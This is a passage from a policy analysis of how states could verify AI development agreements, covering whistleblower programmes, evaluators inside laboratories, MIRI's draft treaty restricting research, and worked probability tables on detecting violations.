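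Experts disagree about how well this would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If *k* people know of a violation and each independently has a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

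1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

The table applies this to a private conversation and to the contributors whom Baker and colleagues counted in papers on two large models.

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, in a private conversation | 2% | 0.2% |
| 85, the core contributors to GPT-4 | 57% | 8% |
| 287, all listed contributors to GPT-4 | 94% | 25% |
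| 1,254, all listed contributors to Gemini | over 99.9% | 71% |

A state could hardly hide a project on the scale of Gemini from a good whistleblower programme unless it chose and watched its staff carefully. Such a programme would be unlikely to expose two people discussing a training recipe. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowing to become less effective if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would then know about a violation.

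The programme would be fairly cheap, but rewards could attract mistaken or malicious accusations. Investigators would need technical experts to check each report, or they might repeat the mistake they made with Xi Xiaoxing. Reports could also expose an employer's secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit them to a narrow list of agreed questions.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies were responding to worries about how fast AI is advancing, so the evaluators would not necessarily look for leaks. But an evaluator with wide access could read training code, attend meetings and ask why a model had improved when the company had used no more chips. This would partly make up for the authorities' lack of technical expertise and their dependence on what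 employers choose to disclose.

Governments already place inspectors in other industries. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas a company that invites evaluators can decide what they see and ask them to leave.

The main drawback is that an evaluator who understands a training recipe well enough to check it can also pass it on. MIRI's draft makes this harder to accept, because auditors supplied by the United States and China would be placed inside selected organisations, and some would work for a rival government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that states might accept verification of something like road traffic data, but that it would be impractical for the Coca-Cola formula, and a training recipe is much closer to the formula.

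Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could let states and companies prove claims without exposing their secrets. This is plausible for computations. Baker and colleagues describe secured computers that would take in a model and output little more than a pass or fail result. It is less plausible when a person does the checking, because an evaluator who sits in on a research meeting will remember more than whether it broke the rules.

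### A treaty that limits research

MIRI's draft agreement is the most restrictive proposal. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would still be allowed if it did not advance general abilities.

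Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power would not last without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). A laboratory could then train it without exceeding the limit.

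#### What inspectors could check

The draft relies heavily on few people being able to do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to the most advanced models numbers in the hundreds. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. This applies a lesson of the weapons cases, that governments have to watch people as well as documents. But Scher and colleagues also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge, so officials could easily miss a newcomer.

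Inspectors could also look for forbidden research when a laboratory applied it. In training runs that the treaty allowed but monitored, they would check that the laboratory used only approved methods and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden work. This is one of the draft's better ideas, because a secret method is of limited use to a state that never trains a model with it.

The draft's monitoring would miss small experiments because it leaves groups of up to 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, so a small team could test a new method for two weeks without having to report it. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but acknowledge that a smaller effort might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

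If officials suspected a site, they could request an inspection, and the state concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, which is enough time to delete a recipe and send its authors home. The draft also requires the council to act by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself.

The two broader studies of verification both suggest that rules on computing would be easier to verify than rules on research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. It considers computing hardware easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because hardware is physical. Baker and colleagues similarly find that algorithms have a small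 physical footprint, and their plan covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. They also warn that a cheating state will violate the part of an agreement where it is least likely to be caught. If a treaty covered both chips and research, that part would probably be research.

#### The cost to open science

The draft would reverse the American policy of leaving fundamental research free unless the government classifies it. DeepSeek's paper on how it trained R1 to reason would probably have been illegal to publish under it, because the paper describes a way of making general-purpose models much more capable. An international body could change the definition of restricted research as the field developed, so a cautious researcher might avoid permitted work near the boundary, and a university might stop teaching it. Nobody can measure this loss in advance. Fouchier's case shows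 how long even specialists can argue about where such a boundary lies.

Scher and colleagues cite the American controls on encryption as a precedent, but a weak one, because foreign programmers wrote hundreds of encryption products while the controls were in force. They have a better precedent in the Asilomar conference of 1975, at which biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists were restraining themselves over a risk they took seriously, and many AI researchers don't share MIRI's view of superintelligence.

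The draft lists several disadvantages, including the loss of useful AI abilities, costs to industry and financial markets, new opportunities for authoritarian governments, leaks of sensitive information through verification, and the end of the American lead. Scher and colleagues think the danger of superintelligence outweighs all of these. A government that thinks the danger is small would have little reason to accept them.

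### The case for an imperfect control

A national control can be worthwhile even if officials detect very few violations, because most companies and researchers obey a rule that they understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valuable training method would be transferred 100 times a year without a control. Eighty of those transfers would be ordinary business by companies that would stop if the law required it, and 20 would be deliberate leaks. Even if officials detected only 1 per cent of the leaks, the control would prevent about 80 transfers. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that most researchers would comply with their proposed research ban because they want to keep their jobs and stay within the law.

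However, a rival may need only one of the remaining 20, so the control's benefit depends on how much it delays the first leak. If leaks to the rival occur at random four times a year on average, the average wait for the first is about three months. If a control reduces them to one a year, the average wait rises to twelve months. Those nine extra months would be a large gain in a field where Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months.

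But the rival's own researchers are also looking for the method. If they would find it in six months on average without any leak, the control raises the expected wait only from two months to four. Delaying leaks is therefore most useful for methods that outsiders are unlikely to discover soon, and a laboratory can judge which methods those are better than an official can.

Supporters can also argue that without a rule the government has no grounds to punish the cases that surface. This is less persuasive for theft by employees, because trade-secret law already covers it and was enough to convict Ding. An export control adds more when the owner agrees to the transfer, because trade-secret law would not stop a laboratory from selling its own training recipe to a foreign partner. Such sales can happen, since the Defense Science Board found companies selling know-how for cash in the 1970s. Unlike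 a private conversation, a sale also leaves contracts, payments and visits for investigators to find.

Rare punishment would probably deter companies more than it would an engineer with a large job offer abroad.

The case for a control also depends on keeping it narrow. Controlling a few unpublished methods would burden a few laboratories, but a rule covering training methods in general could require thousands of researchers to ask permission for work that people abroad already publish.

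### Why a treaty needs better detection

A national control is meant to slow a rival, so each transfer it prevents helps, even if others get through. It does not depend on the rival's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the United States might not need an international agreement in the short term if strict chip controls and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead.

Under a treaty, a state agrees to hold back its own research on the understanding that others are doing the same. If one side cheats, the other has given up progress and received little in return. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Better verification can make a deal possible by giving each side reason to believe the other is complying.

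Low detection rates do much more damage here. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its treaty partner is running a secret research programme. Let *p* be the chance of detecting such a programme in a year. If a year passes without a discovery, the government should revise its suspicion to

0.2(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.2*p*).

The table shows the result after one year and after five. It assumes that the programme runs throughout, that the chance of detection is the same each year, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

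| Chance of detection each year | Suspicion after one quiet year | Suspicion after five quiet years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 2.4% | under 0.001% |

If a government detects only 1 per cent of violations, five years without a discovery are almost no evidence of compliance. The hypothetical national control still stopped 80 out of 100 transfers at the same detection rate because the companies were willing to obey. Under a treaty, each government doubts whether its partner is willing to do so.

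A government that overlooked this could be worse off than with no treaty, because it would stop its own work and take the lack of detected violations as reassurance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and Baker and colleagues describe it as notoriously violated. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, but no state has ever requested one. States signed both treaties anyway, so they sometimes accept a ban they can't check well. They may be less willing if they believe a small secret programme could give its owner a decisive advantage.

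If a treaty mainly limited computing power, the two sides would not necessarily need to catch every forbidden conversation, because a secret method would matter less if its inventors could not train a large model with it. But if efficiency kept improving threefold each year, inspectors would have to lower the limit by the same factor to hold models' abilities constant, and within a few years they would be trying to monitor much smaller groups of chips.
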